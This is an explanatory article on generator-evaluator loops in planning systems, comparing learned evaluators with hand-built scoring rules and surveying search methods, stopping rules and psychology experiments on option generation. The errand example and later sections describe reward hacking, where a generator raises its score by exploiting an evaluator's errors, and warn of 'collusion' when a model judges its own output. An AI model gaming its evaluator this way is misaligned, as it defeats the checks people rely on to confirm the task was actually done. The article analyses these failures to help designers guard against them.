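# Generator-evaluator loops in planning, and whether learned evaluators can replace hand-built scoring rules

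## The idea, its terms and the argument for it

In a generator-evaluator loop, one part of a planning system, the generator, proposes candidate plans, and another part, the evaluator, judges them. The planner then keeps a plan, revises one, or has the generator produce more. People seem to decide in a similar way, by weighing the few options that come to mind, mostly without a formula. This suggests that a machine could learn to judge plans from examples, and that engineers could then write fewer scoring formulas by hand. For this to work, the learned evaluator has to stay accurate on the plans a generator produces when it is optimized for high scores.

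Terms vary between papers, and "critic", "grader", "judge" and "verifier" all refer to some kind of evaluator. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), which tests language models on database queries and mathematical problems, calls the evaluator a "discriminator". It also adds a third component, the planning method, which ranks the candidates and coordinates the generator and discriminator.

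### Early history

The loop is about as old as artificial intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described people as searching for possible solutions, generating them out of other elements, and evaluating partial solutions and cues. They acknowledged that this description was not particularly novel, but they contributed a program that carried out the process. The program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in elementary logic and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. The best exhaustive search they could devise would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes.

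In 1957 the same three men built the General Problem Solver, the subject of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Its user defined the objects and the permitted operations, and the program created subgoals that brought it closer to the goal. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but on real-world problems the number of possible sequences of operations grew too fast for it. The program was meant as psychology as well as engineering. In a later guide to it, a RAND memorandum, Newell wrote that it was for studying both the general mechanisms of problem solving and the way humans solve problems.

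Newell and Simon stated the general scheme, generate-and-test, most plainly in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. They used chess to show why this is hard. The test for checkmate is simple, but nobody has a generator that produces winning strategies directly, so a player generates moves and judges them by "approximate, and often erroneous, measures". Checkmate is an example of what this field calls ground truth, a check of success that does not depend on the evaluator's estimate. A score for how promising a position looks in the middle of the game is only an estimate, and most everyday planning has to rely on estimates like this.

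Psychologists arrived at a similar unit, which Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) named test-operate-test-exit in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They argued against the behaviourist view that a stimulus leads straight to a response, and held that something between the two had to monitor progress. TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* gives the standard example of hammering a nail, in which a person tests whether the nail is flush with the surface, strikes it if it sticks up, and repeats until it is flush. Numan (2015), in *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, describes the test as a comparison between the outcome a creature expects and the outcome it gets, with behaviour continuing until the two match. The unit corrects one course of action as it goes and does not choose among several. It also relies on a standard that is already settled,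 as in the example, where everyone can see whether the nail is flush.

### Three errands and a hill

Suppose a person who tires easily has three errands to run, at a pharmacy, a post office and a grocer's. A generator proposes plans, each with an order for the errands and a route. The planner chooses among them using a hand-built scoring rule, which is a fixed formula or checklist that people write to score each plan. In this example, the score is 100 minus the number of minutes the plan takes.

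Plan A takes 70 minutes on a route over a hill and scores 30. Plan B takes 85 minutes on flat ground and scores 15. Plan A is chosen because it scores higher under the rule, and the person arrives home exhausted.

Now replace the rule with a learned evaluator, one whose standard comes from training on examples, comparisons or outcomes. The training data are the person's past choices: pairs of written plans, with a record of which one the person took. A common way to learn from such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every plan *x* a score *r*(*x*) and assumes that

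P(person takes B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and the larger the gap between their scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to decide how much a hill should count. If the person has regularly accepted an extra 25 minutes to avoid a climb, the scores will reflect that, and the learned evaluator will pick B because it takes only 15 minutes longer than A.

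Then the generator proposes plan C. It follows the same hilly route as A and takes the same 70 minutes, but its description contains the words "easy walk". In the past choices, those words tended to appear in plans the person took, because whoever wrote the descriptions used them accurately. So training attached a high score to the phrase as well as to flat ground, and C now scores higher than B. The old rule would have given C the same score as A, because it ignores the wording of the description. C is a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors without doing the task better.

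The rule's author could add the missing penalty for hills, but would have to decide how large to make it. If the penalty is 10, A still wins by 20 to 15. If it is 20, B wins by 15 to 10. The result changes at 15, and measuring distances or times won't show which side of 15 the penalty should be on. The author will probably pick a round number. There will also be situations that the author did not foresee, such as a bus that goes up the hill, a heavy bag on the way back from the grocer's, a heatwave, or a flat route with nowhere to sit down. Each needs another term with its own weight, and the terms interact (the bag matters more in the heat).

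### The argument and its hidden premise

The case for learned evaluators generalises from the hill. It runs in four steps:

1. People can judge plans by standards they cannot write down.
2. A machine can learn such judgments from examples.
3. A learned evaluator can then score new plans.
4. So a planner needs fewer hand-written rules.

People sometimes turn down a flat without quite being able to say why, which supports the first step. The second has some experimental support, though it comes from grading texts, not plans. Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, argue that scoring principles designed by people are costly and often don't match the scores people give. They instead learn the principles from graded examples. A search procedure starts with no criteria. At each move, a language model either adds a criterion or makes an existing one stricter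 or more lenient, and the search favours the sets of criteria that bring the model's scores closest to the human ones.

They tried this on a standard collection of essays with three language models, measuring agreement with the human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement fell for all three models when they had to write their own criteria before grading instead of simply giving a grade. For the smallest model, it fell from 0.29 to 0.12. With the learned criteria, agreement rose to 0.32 for the smallest model and from 0.09 to 0.30 for the largest. Further training in applying the criteria brought the smallest model to 0.38. So the human grades did contain a standard that a machine could partly recover, though 0.38 is a long way from 1. When the task was to predict the star ratings of product reviews, the learned criteria barely helped the two smaller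 models. The criteria that did badly came from language models, not from an experienced teacher, so the experiment is weaker evidence against rules that people write with care.

The problem is in the third step, because "new plans" can mean two things. The essays in Meng and Mao's test were new to the evaluator, but nobody had written them to get a high score from it. A planner's candidates are selected for their scores, because the planner keeps the highest-scoring plans or trains the generator to produce more like them. This selection favors good plans but also plans that the evaluator overrates, and the score alone cannot separate the two. Plan C is new in this second sense. The argument therefore also has to assume that **the evaluator stays accurate on the plans that the generator comes to produce**, which its usual statement leaves out.

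This premise is harder to meet with some generators than with others. If the generator only ever lists the three or four ordinary ways of getting around town, an evaluator that has learned from ordinary choices is good enough. The premise becomes harder to meet as the generator proposes more candidates, proposes stranger ones, or is trained more to score well.

Hand-built rules need the premise too. Under "100 minus minutes", staying at home gets the best score, 100. The rule's author never thought to exclude this plan because no sensible generator of errand routes would propose it. But anyone who reads the formula can see the flaw, and adding one condition (all three errands done) removes it. The weight that a learned evaluator gives to the phrase "easy walk" is harder to find among its many other learned numbers, and people will most likely discover it only after it has misled them.

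Designers can also train an evaluator to catch the generator's particular mistakes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that plan towards targets invented by a generator, some of which are impossible to reach. A feasibility evaluator, trained on data augmented for the purpose, let several kinds of planning agent reject impossible targets and greatly reduced the harm those targets did. The hidden premise held in practice here, but for a question with a factual answer that the environment can supply. It is harder to check whether an outing will be too tiring for a particular person, so examples of the evaluator's mistakes are also harder to collect.

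### From written formulas to models that judge themselves

In practice, the options usually fall somewhere between a bare formula and an evaluator with no rules in it. People still decide what counts as a good plan at every point in this range, but they do so in different parts of the system.

In a hand-written scoring formula, the design decisions are visible in the choice of terms and weights. A language model can also write the scoring code, which is fixed and readable once written. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to problems where a planner must find the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Such planners rely on a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, the standard search method A* is certain to return a lowest-cost plan. One way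 to get such an estimate is to ignore most of the facts in a problem and solve the simplified version, which never costs more than the original. The language model writes a program that selects the facts to keep. A poor selection slows the search, but A* still returns a lowest-cost plan. The resulting programs matched or beat the best of five rival methods in four of seven problem domains.

People had to decide which programs to keep, however, and they did it with a hand-built scoring rule:

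score = valid × (1 + effort + time).

"Valid" is 1 or 0. The other two terms reward the planner, on a logarithmic scale, for searching less and taking less time. Phung and colleagues gave these two terms equal weight and set the range for effort at 100 to 1,000,000 search steps, so a planner that needs 10,000 earns half a point. These choices are reasonable, and they are of the same sort as the penalty for the hill. The difference is that this formula scores the programs that help to score plans, rather than the plans themselves.

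Readable output can also be checked by other tools. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), a language model writes the rules by which a planner acts, symbolic tools test the rules and report why they fail, and a second language model looks for tasks on which the rules fail. The second model does this by varying the settings of a given task generator, such as the number of boxes in a box-pushing puzzle, so the check does not cover tasks the generator cannot produce.

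Further along, the standard is a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, which an LLM judge (a language model asked to score or compare candidates) applies. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a typical rubric for scoring a language model's reasoning. It lists items such as coherence and the satisfaction of constraints, each with a weight, and the final score is the weighted total. Someone must still choose the weights, and the judge must also interpret the words. If a rubric rewards plans for being "not too tiring", the judge may well give plan C full marks. Learning the rubric from data, as Meng and Mao do, shifts some of these decisions to whoever graded the examples, but their search still gives every criterion equal weight to save computation.

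A reward model is a learned evaluator with no stated criteria. It outputs a number used to train a generator or select among its outputs, and the errand evaluator with its Bradley-Terry scores is a small example. People still make decisions about the training data, such as whose choices to record, which pairs of plans to compare and how many examples are enough. If the records cover only dry days, the evaluator will learn nothing about rain, and reading the model will not reveal the omission. The comparisons need not come from people. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trains an LLM judge entirely on synthetic preference pairs, whereas earlier work had mostly used human-annotated ones, and the judge outperformed its rivals on a standard benchmark with fewer pairs. Someone still had to design the procedure that generates the pairs and determines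 which member of each is better.

At the far end, a model judges its own work. The LLM judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* is the same model that generated the candidates. This removes the need for a separate evaluator, but it is also where the hidden premise is least likely to hold. If a model writes "easy walk" because it associates the phrase with good plans, the same association will raise the score when it judges the plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of "collusion" between generator and evaluator whenever the evaluator is another language model. It recommends compilers and test suites where the task allows them, but accepts that subjective criteria need a model as judge. "Collusion" may be too strong a word, since two copies of one model can share a mistake without any coordination. The human decisions at this end are in the prompt and in the text from which the model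 learned, most of it written by people who were not planning errands for anyone.

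## How a generate-and-judge cycle works

Planners of this kind differ in detail, but most of them repeat some version of six steps:

1. The generator proposes one or more candidates, which may be whole plans or only the first steps of plans.
2. The planner predicts what each candidate would lead to.
3. The evaluator judges the candidates by those predictions.
4. The planner keeps some candidates and discards the others.
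5. The generator receives information from the judging, such as a score or a written comment.
6. The planner stops and returns a plan, or goes back to step 1.

Many planners skip a step. The errand planner skipped step 2, so the words "easy walk" could raise plan C's score. If it had looked up the gradient of every street at step 2 and given the evaluator only the result, it would have given C exactly the same score as A.

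Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) describe the cycle formally in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*. At round t, the generator proposes X_t, and the evaluator returns a score S_t and feedback V_t. A ground-truth label Y_t is 1 if the proposal is correct and 0 if it isn't, but the loop usually runs without this label because the real check is slow or expensive. The generator can use all previous proposals, scores and feedback to make its next proposal, so it gets plenty of information about what the evaluator accepts but no direct information about what is correct.

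### Best-of-n, revision and tree search

Best-of-n is the simplest arrangement. The generator produces n candidates independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one. The generator gets no feedback. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for medical questions, where a fixed generator writes several lines of reasoning and a separately trained evaluator picks one. In a variant, the evaluator only removes bad candidates and the planner returns the most common answer among the rest, so a single overrated candidate counts as one vote instead of deciding the result.

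The planner can only return a candidate that the generator produced. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality, in which the share of tasks where selection gives a correct answer is at most the share where the pool contains one. If the generator produces five candidates per task, and they include a correct answer on 80 of 100 tasks, a perfect evaluator gets 80 right and a real one gets fewer. Improving the evaluator brings the result closer to 80, but getting more than 80 right requires different candidates.

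In revision, the generator rewrites a candidate plan in response to the evaluator's written critique, and the evaluator then judges the new version. Suppose that plan A from the errand example, the 70-minute route over the hill, also visits the grocer's first.

In round one, the evaluator rejects A with the critique "The route climbs the hill, and this person usually accepts up to 25 extra minutes to avoid a climb." The generator keeps the order of the errands but moves the walk to flat streets. The resulting plan, B, takes 85 minutes. In round two, the evaluator rejects B because "the grocer's comes first, so the person carries a heavy bag to the other two stops." The generator moves the grocer's to the end. The new plan, D, takes 90 minutes, still within 25 minutes of A, and the evaluator passes it.

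Best-of-n could not have returned D from a pool of A, B and C. The revision worked because each critique was about a fault in the walk itself. If the first critique had been only "this sounds tiring", the generator could have changed either the route or its description, and either change might have satisfied the evaluator.

Tree search judges plans before they are complete. *STATe-of-Thoughts* uses a common version called beam search. The generator writes several possible next steps for each unfinished plan. The evaluator scores all the extended plans, the planner keeps the best k, and the process repeats up to a fixed depth. A final evaluation then compares the finished plans. In the errands example, the first layer has three partial plans, one for each possible first stop. With k = 2, the planner would probably drop "grocer's first" because of the bag and extend the other two. Dropping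 plans early saves the work of completing poor ones, but the planner cannot go back to a beginning it has dropped. If the grocer's closes at noon, the best plan may well start there, and the evaluator would have to score that first step highly before the rest of the plan exists.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps its options open for longer. Chi, Yang and Klein (2025), in *THOUGHTSCULPT*, apply it to writing tasks, where each point in the tree is a complete draft. Their planner repeats four phases. It selects a draft to work on, and the generator expands it into several new drafts. The planner then simulates, which means that it carries on from one of the new drafts for a few steps to see how things turn out. Finally it passes the resulting score back up the tree and updates the estimate for every draft along the way. To select a draft x, the planner uses a formula called UCB1:

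UCB1(x) = v(x) + c × √(ln n(parent) / n(x)).

Here v(x) is the draft's score, n(x) is how often the search has visited it, n(parent) is the same count for the draft above it, and c sets how much the planner favours less-visited drafts. Suppose c is 1 and the parent has had 10 visits. A draft with a score of 0.6 and 8 visits gets 1.14, while one with a score of 0.5 and 2 visits gets 1.57, so the planner works on the lower-scoring draft next. A draft with a poor early score can therefore still be chosen later.

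A system can also combine these arrangements. Chi and colleagues' system builds a tree of drafts, in which the generator makes each new draft by revising its parent in response to a critique.

### Choices in the design

A score is enough to rank drafts, but it gives the generator little information about what to change. The evaluator in Chi and colleagues' system therefore returns both a score, which guides the search, and a written comment, which guides the next draft. The comment can address the draft as a whole or item by item. For story outlines, they used itemised comments so that each one led to a change in a particular place.

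Critiques can be wrong, and a generator that follows every one of them will spoil some good plans. Tomihari and Ichikawa guard against this with a method called Verify-Repair-Reselect. The evaluator reports how far each requirement is satisfied, violated or undecided, and the generator is told to re-examine the reported faults and ignore any that lack support. The generator then writes three new candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a new solution using a different approach. These compete against the original winner. The method beat plain selection in 9 of 16 combinations of model and test.

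The planner combines its judgments on separate requirements by multiplying them. A candidate with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.16, and a candidate with three scores of 0.6 gets 0.22. Averaging would reverse the order (0.67 against 0.60). Multiplying makes sense if a plan is useless when it fails any one requirement. It is also a hand-built scoring rule, even though the individual judgments come from a language model.

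Evaluators can score candidates one at a time or compare them in pairs. A comparison needs no scale, and most people would find it easier to say which of two walks is more tiring than to rate a walk at 6 out of 10. Comparing every pair takes more evaluations, since five candidates make ten pairs. Language models also tend to be swayed by the order in which they see two candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa run each comparison in both orders, and they compare only the top two candidates to limit the computation. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) presents an evaluator that judges all the candidates together. Its confidence matched its actual success rate better than the confidence of evaluators that scored each candidate in isolation.

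An evaluator that judges individual steps can show where a plan goes wrong, so the planner can abandon it at that point. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the evaluator estimates the probability that each step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, and multiplies these probabilities to score the plan. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so a longer plan scores lower even when every step looks equally sound. The lower score is justified if each step really has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, but if the evaluator gives 0.95 to every step in which it finds no error, the score mostly reflects the plan's length.

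The same model can fill every role, as in Tomihari and Ichikawa's experiments, but the evaluator may then repeat the generator's mistakes. A separate evaluator can have its own training and tools. The medical evaluator has both and can judge the output of any fixed generator.

A generator can repeat an old mistake if the loop discards earlier critiques. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short example program from the AI developer, gives the generator all of its previous attempts but only the latest critique. By the third round of the errand example, the generator's instructions would no longer contain the objection to the hill, so it could bring the hill back to save time. Keeping every critique would prevent that, and would also give the generator more information about what the evaluator lets through.

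Anthropic's program stops only when the evaluator returns "PASS", with no limit on the number of rounds. In the example run, the user asks for a small data structure with three fast operations. The evaluator finds the first version fast enough but sends it back for error handling and documentation, because its instructions include style and best practices. The code therefore has to meet a stricter standard than the user's before the loop ends. Other loops stop sooner. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes adaptive best-of-n, which ends as soon as one candidate's score reaches a threshold, and the planner in *STATe-of-Thoughts* can stop when the reasoning so far is sufficient.

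All of these rules depend on the evaluator's accuracy, and the risk of accepting a bad plan grows with every round. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad plans and the generator produces only bad plans. After 20 independent proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A generator that adapts to the feedback may produce a bad plan that passes sooner.

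Hegazy and colleagues designed a stopping rule that limits such false acceptances. It needs a log of past runs in which someone ran the real check. For each new proposal, the rule mixes the latest few scores with the corresponding scores of past proposals that turned out to be wrong. A betting scheme then spreads one unit of money over the mix, putting more on scores that resemble those of correct proposals. The stake on the new proposal, multiplied by the number of items in the mix, is its e-value, which measures the evidence for it. If the proposal is wrong, nothing systematically distinguishes it from the other items, so its e-value averages at most 1.

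To accept a single proposal, the rule requires an e-value of at least 1/(αγ), where α is the tolerated rate of false acceptances and γ is the share of α assigned to the round. With α at 10 per cent and split evenly over 20 rounds, the threshold is 200. No stake can exceed the whole unit, so the mix must contain at least 200 items, which means at least 199 logged failures from that round. Hegazy and colleagues use the log to relax this schedule where the data permit. Their guarantee holds however the generator adapts within a run, but it assumes that new runs resemble the logged ones, so retraining the generator would require a new log.

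### Loops that also train their parts

In the loops described so far, the generator and the evaluator stay fixed, so each new problem starts from the same two components. Other loops use the search results to train the generator, the evaluator or both. When the generator is trained this way, it gradually gets better at producing whatever scored well, so optimization against the evaluator accumulates across problems.

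AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, trains both its generator and its evaluator, starting from random settings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates how the game will end. The move probabilities act as the generator, often called the policy network, and v acts as the evaluator, often called the value network.

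For every move during training, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, in which p suggests moves to explore and v judges the positions they lead to. The search returns its own set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move, and the program plays a move drawn from π. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

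(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² trains the evaluator to predict the actual result. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is 0.64. The term −π · log p trains the generator to imitate the search, so that it learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. The remaining term keeps the network's parameters θ small, which makes it less likely to memorise individual games.

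The final score in this loop comes from the rules of the game, so the program doesn't have to learn it. The one exception is that the designers ended very long chess and shogi games and counted them as draws. The search also uses the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move. As the generator improves, it leads the program into new kinds of position, and the evaluator then trains on the results of those games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue that keeps recent games and drops old ones. If v overrates some type of position, the search will steer towards it, the results will be worse than v predicted, and training will lower v for those positions.

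The search also limits the damage from remaining errors. Chess programs traditionally used minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides and backs up a single position's score to the top of the tree. Silver and colleagues point out that this also carries up the evaluator's largest errors. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Averaging helps less when the errors all point the same way, as they would if an evaluator scored every plan containing "easy walk" too highly.

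Its successor MuZero can search without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), a learned model predicts the moves, the value and the immediate reward from an internal representation of the situation. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that MuZero's search chooses its actions and produces targets for training. The target for the predicted reward, though, is still the reward the environment gave.

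### A recent planner with four learned parts

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots that walk or move objects. Its generator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of actions. Five learned models of the world, trained on different samples of the robot's experience, predict what the actions would do. A reward model predicts the reward at each step, and a value function estimates everything that comes after the last step. The score of a plan with h steps is

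J = Σ γ^i r(s_i, a_i) + γ^h V(s_h),

where the sum runs over i from 0 to h − 1, r is the predicted reward for action a_i in state s_i, V is the value of the state the plan ends in, and γ (0.99 here) makes later rewards count slightly less.

The planner uses beam search. It samples some action sequences, keeps the best ones, fixes the first action in each, and makes several copies of each sequence. It then adds noise to the remaining actions in each copy and has the generator clean them up again, which produces variations on the promising plans. It scores these variations, keeps the best, fixes the next action, and repeats. Replacing this procedure with a best-of-n filter on a two-legged walking task reduced the total reward from 5,546 to 3,177.

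Training makes the evaluator's accuracy especially important, because the generator learns to reproduce the plans with the highest scores. The system also adjusts some of those plans, action by action, in the direction that raises J fastest. Without any such variation, the generator kept learning from near copies of its own output, and the reward on the walking task fell to 1,652. The paper proves that, with the scoring models held fixed and under idealised conditions, repeated training concentrates the generator on plans with the highest possible J. If an error in J gives a poor plan the highest score, the same theorem implies that the generator will concentrate on that plan.

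This happened to some extent with a four-legged robot called Ant. When choosing actions, the planner normally scored each plan by the most optimistic of the five world models. On Ant, it picked plans that scored very well under one model but failed under slight errors, which ended the episode early. The remedy was to act on the median prediction and train on the lowest of the five. On the walking task, a version with a single world model earned a reward of only 1,998, because with one model there was no disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

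The planner also keeps acting in its environment and refits its models to what happens, so carrying out an overrated plan produces evidence that its score was too high. And although the reward model is learned, it is trained to match a reward that the environment supplies. In the task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, that reward is a hand-written formula combining the block's distance from its target, the robot's distance from the block, and small penalties for touching the walls. An errand planner would have no such formula to learn from.

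### Choosing an approach before generating

All of these loops begin by generating. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) argue that people first size up the problem and decide how to tackle it, and that the loops leave this step out. They cite a finding that language models which start on a poor line of reasoning seldom recover, and lose about 20 per cent in accuracy. They translate two theories of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, into algorithms.

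In John Flavell's 1979 theory, for example, the system starts with a monitoring step, in which it retrieves stored information about itself, the task and the available strategies, and estimates how hard the task is. It then picks a strategy and carries it out. In the verification step, it checks whether the result is coherent, plausible and closer to the goal, and it uses the experience to update its stored information for the next cycle. In the errand example, the system might detect during monitoring that the day is hot and the person is already tired, and choose to do only the pharmacy today. A generator that started by listing routes for three errands would not have given the evaluator this option.

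The other theory, which Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990, concerns memory. Oh and Gobet's version of it keeps two running counts while someone tries to recall an answer, one of evidence that the answer is in memory and one of evidence that it isn't. Weak evidence overall leads to a more intensive search, and the search ends when the negative evidence is ahead. An answer also needs enough confidence behind it, but the required level falls as effort mounts:

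threshold = starting threshold × e^(−α × burden),

where the burden counts the rounds and failed attempts so far, and α sets how quickly the standard drops. With a starting threshold of 0.8 and α at 0.05, a burden of 8 brings the threshold down to 0.54, and an answer with a confidence of 0.6 that failed at the outset now passes.

Lowering the standard over time is sensible for a person whose time is limited, but it contradicts the advice of Hegazy and colleagues, whose rule must become stricter as the allowance for error is spread over more rounds. If the generator adapts to its evaluator, a planner with falling standards would be increasingly likely to accept a bad plan. The exponential form is Oh and Gobet's interpretation of the theory, and they say they have tested none of this.

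*STATe-of-Thoughts* implements part of this idea. Its controller chooses an approach, such as arguing from an example, before the generator writes each step. In a creative writing test, this produced more varied and more highly rated texts than repeated sampling did. However, the controller picks from a list that people wrote beforehand, and it has no equivalent of Flavell's growing store of knowledge about which strategies work.

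## Experiments on how people and animals find and weigh options

A person deciding what to cook could make any of several thousand dishes but usually thinks of three or four, which psychologists call the consideration set. This set corresponds to the generator's output, although the person can seldom say where the options came from. If people used the same kind of judgment to produce the options and to choose among them, the generator-evaluator loop would be a poor description of how people plan.

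Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, tested the hypothesis that people think of options based on cached values and choose among them based on context-specific values. They ran nine experiments, with 3,972 people after exclusions. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action has generally been, regardless of the present situation. A context-specific value comes from working out what the action would lead to now. For example, serving steak may have a high cached value for someone who has usually enjoyed it, but a low context-specific value tonight because the guest is vegetarian.

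### Dinner after dental surgery

In ordinary life the two values mostly agree, so an experiment needs a situation in which they differ. In Study 1, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid foods that are moist, contain seeds or need a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to say what they would cook themselves for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately. After that, they rated each food from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general and on how well it suited the situation.

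The foods that came to mind for the 185 people in the analysis were mostly foods they liked. For general liking, 66 per cent of the foods scored above the midpoint of the scale and 13 per cent below it. For fit to the situation, the figures were 49 and 33 per cent. In a statistical model that included both ratings, general liking predicted which foods came to mind more strongly (standardized coefficient 0.47) than fit to the situation did (0.16).

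The final choice followed the opposite pattern. Fit strongly predicted which food a person picked from their own list. Of the foods people chose, 85 per cent were above the midpoint for fit and about 3 per cent were below it. General liking did not make a food more likely to be chosen. The trend was slightly in the other direction, but fell just short of statistical significance.

The result about the final choice is more secure than the one about what comes to mind, because each person listed the foods they were choosing from. Nobody knows which other foods a person could have thought of, so Morris and colleagues had to infer how liking a food affects its chance of coming to mind. They assumed that people know roughly as many foods they like as foods they don't, and that nothing else connected with liking brings a food to mind. If most people know more foods they like, the 0.47 partly reflects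 that.

The lists also depend on memory. A person may forget a dish they dismissed in half a second, or add one that seems plausible afterwards. In a pilot experiment with 599 people, the average list had 3.7 foods, and people given longer to decide listed more. That is to be expected if the lists reflect real consideration, but it does not show that they are complete.

Two further studies varied the dinner. In Study 2, the meal was for a friend on crutches who was allergic to seeds and disliked chewy or moist food, and the cook would not eat any of it. The cook's own taste should have mattered much less, but it still predicted what came to mind more strongly than fit did (0.57 against 0.17). Study 3 also asked how often people ate each food, because people tend to eat what they like, so familiarity alone might explain the first result. Liking was still the strongest predictor (0.34, against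 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for fit). Fit was again the main influence on the final choice, but with 105 people the effect was only marginally significant.

### Twelve months with a price

The next experiments used the months of the year as options, which removed the guesswork about unlisted ones. In Study 4, each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random for each person, and people learned the values over 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to answer an unrelated question, which asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Later letters earned more money, so May was the best answer. The instructions stressed that the old points no longer mattered.

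The old points still influenced which months people thought of, but the effect was modest. In the fitted model, going from 1 point to 12 raised the odds that a month came to mind by roughly 40 per cent. A preregistered replication and a third study found effects of similar size. People chose among the months that came to mind by their third letters, and the points had no detectable influence on that choice. Because the points were assigned at random, this is much better evidence than the dinners that past value itself brings options to mind.

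The very worst months also came to mind a little more often than middling ones, which suggests that extremes stand out and that value alone does not explain which months people think of. Study 7 tested whether extremity could explain the whole pattern by giving half of its 1,787 participants months that lost points. If it could, the months with the biggest losses should have come to mind most often in that group, but neither they nor the months with the smallest losses did. Better options clearly came to mind more often when months had earned points, but not when months had only lost them.

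In Study 8, the simplest test, Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. Liked foods were over six times as likely to come to mind when people searched for a bad meal as disliked foods were when people searched for a good one. A version with months gave a result in the same direction, but it pooled two rounds of data, only one of which was significant by itself.

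The human generator keeps producing options that have usually been good, even when the question rules them out, and the evaluator then has to reject them. In the errand example, someone thinks first of the usual pharmacy on the day it is shut. People seem unable to reverse the effect of liking on their search, as they could if it worked like a search filter that a car buyer can set to show cars either above or below $20,000.

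An earlier experiment suggests how much past value contributes, and how much this varies between people. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, taught people point values for fourteen common nouns and then asked eight unrelated questions, such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters. They fitted several models to the answers of 205 people. In the model that fitted best, a person first draws a small set of words, and the chance that word *i* enters the set is proportional to

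e^(β × (w × past value of *i* + (1 − w) × present value of *i*)),

where β sets how strongly value affects the draw and w is the share of the weighting that comes from past value. The average w was 0.17, and about half the participants had a w below 0.1.

A word's present value can only have influenced the draw roughly, because people had not yet counted any lines. Phillips and colleagues suppose that people used a rough cue, such as the word's length. They also restricted each person's model to words that the person could recall at the end, so that forgetting low-value words could not produce the result.

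### What a short list saves

Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why a mind might work like this. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a cached value takes no time, working out a context-specific value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action can act once, while one that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times. An agent that evaluates only the five actions with the highest cached values takes 30 units each time, so it can act about 34 times.

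How well these agents do depends on the correlation between the two kinds of value. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By a rough calculation, the habitual agent earns about 1.6 per action and 66 in total, while the agent with a list of five earns about 2.4 per action and 82 in total. The exhaustive agent finds an action worth about 3.2 but performs it only once.

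In the simulations with an imperfect correlation, agents earned the most when they considered between 2 and 12 actions. When the correlation was perfect, habit did best, because the first action to come to mind was always the right one. Lists drawn at random did much worse than lists drawn by cached value. Evaluating every option did nearly as well as evaluating a short list only when there were few options and acting took a long time, which is roughly the case for someone choosing among twenty flats.

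In simulations that Phillips and colleagues ran in 2018, an agent that chose from a short list of ten options did badly when past values were poor predictors of present ones, because the best options seldom reached the list. Best-of-n has the same limit, since it can only pick from the candidates it samples.

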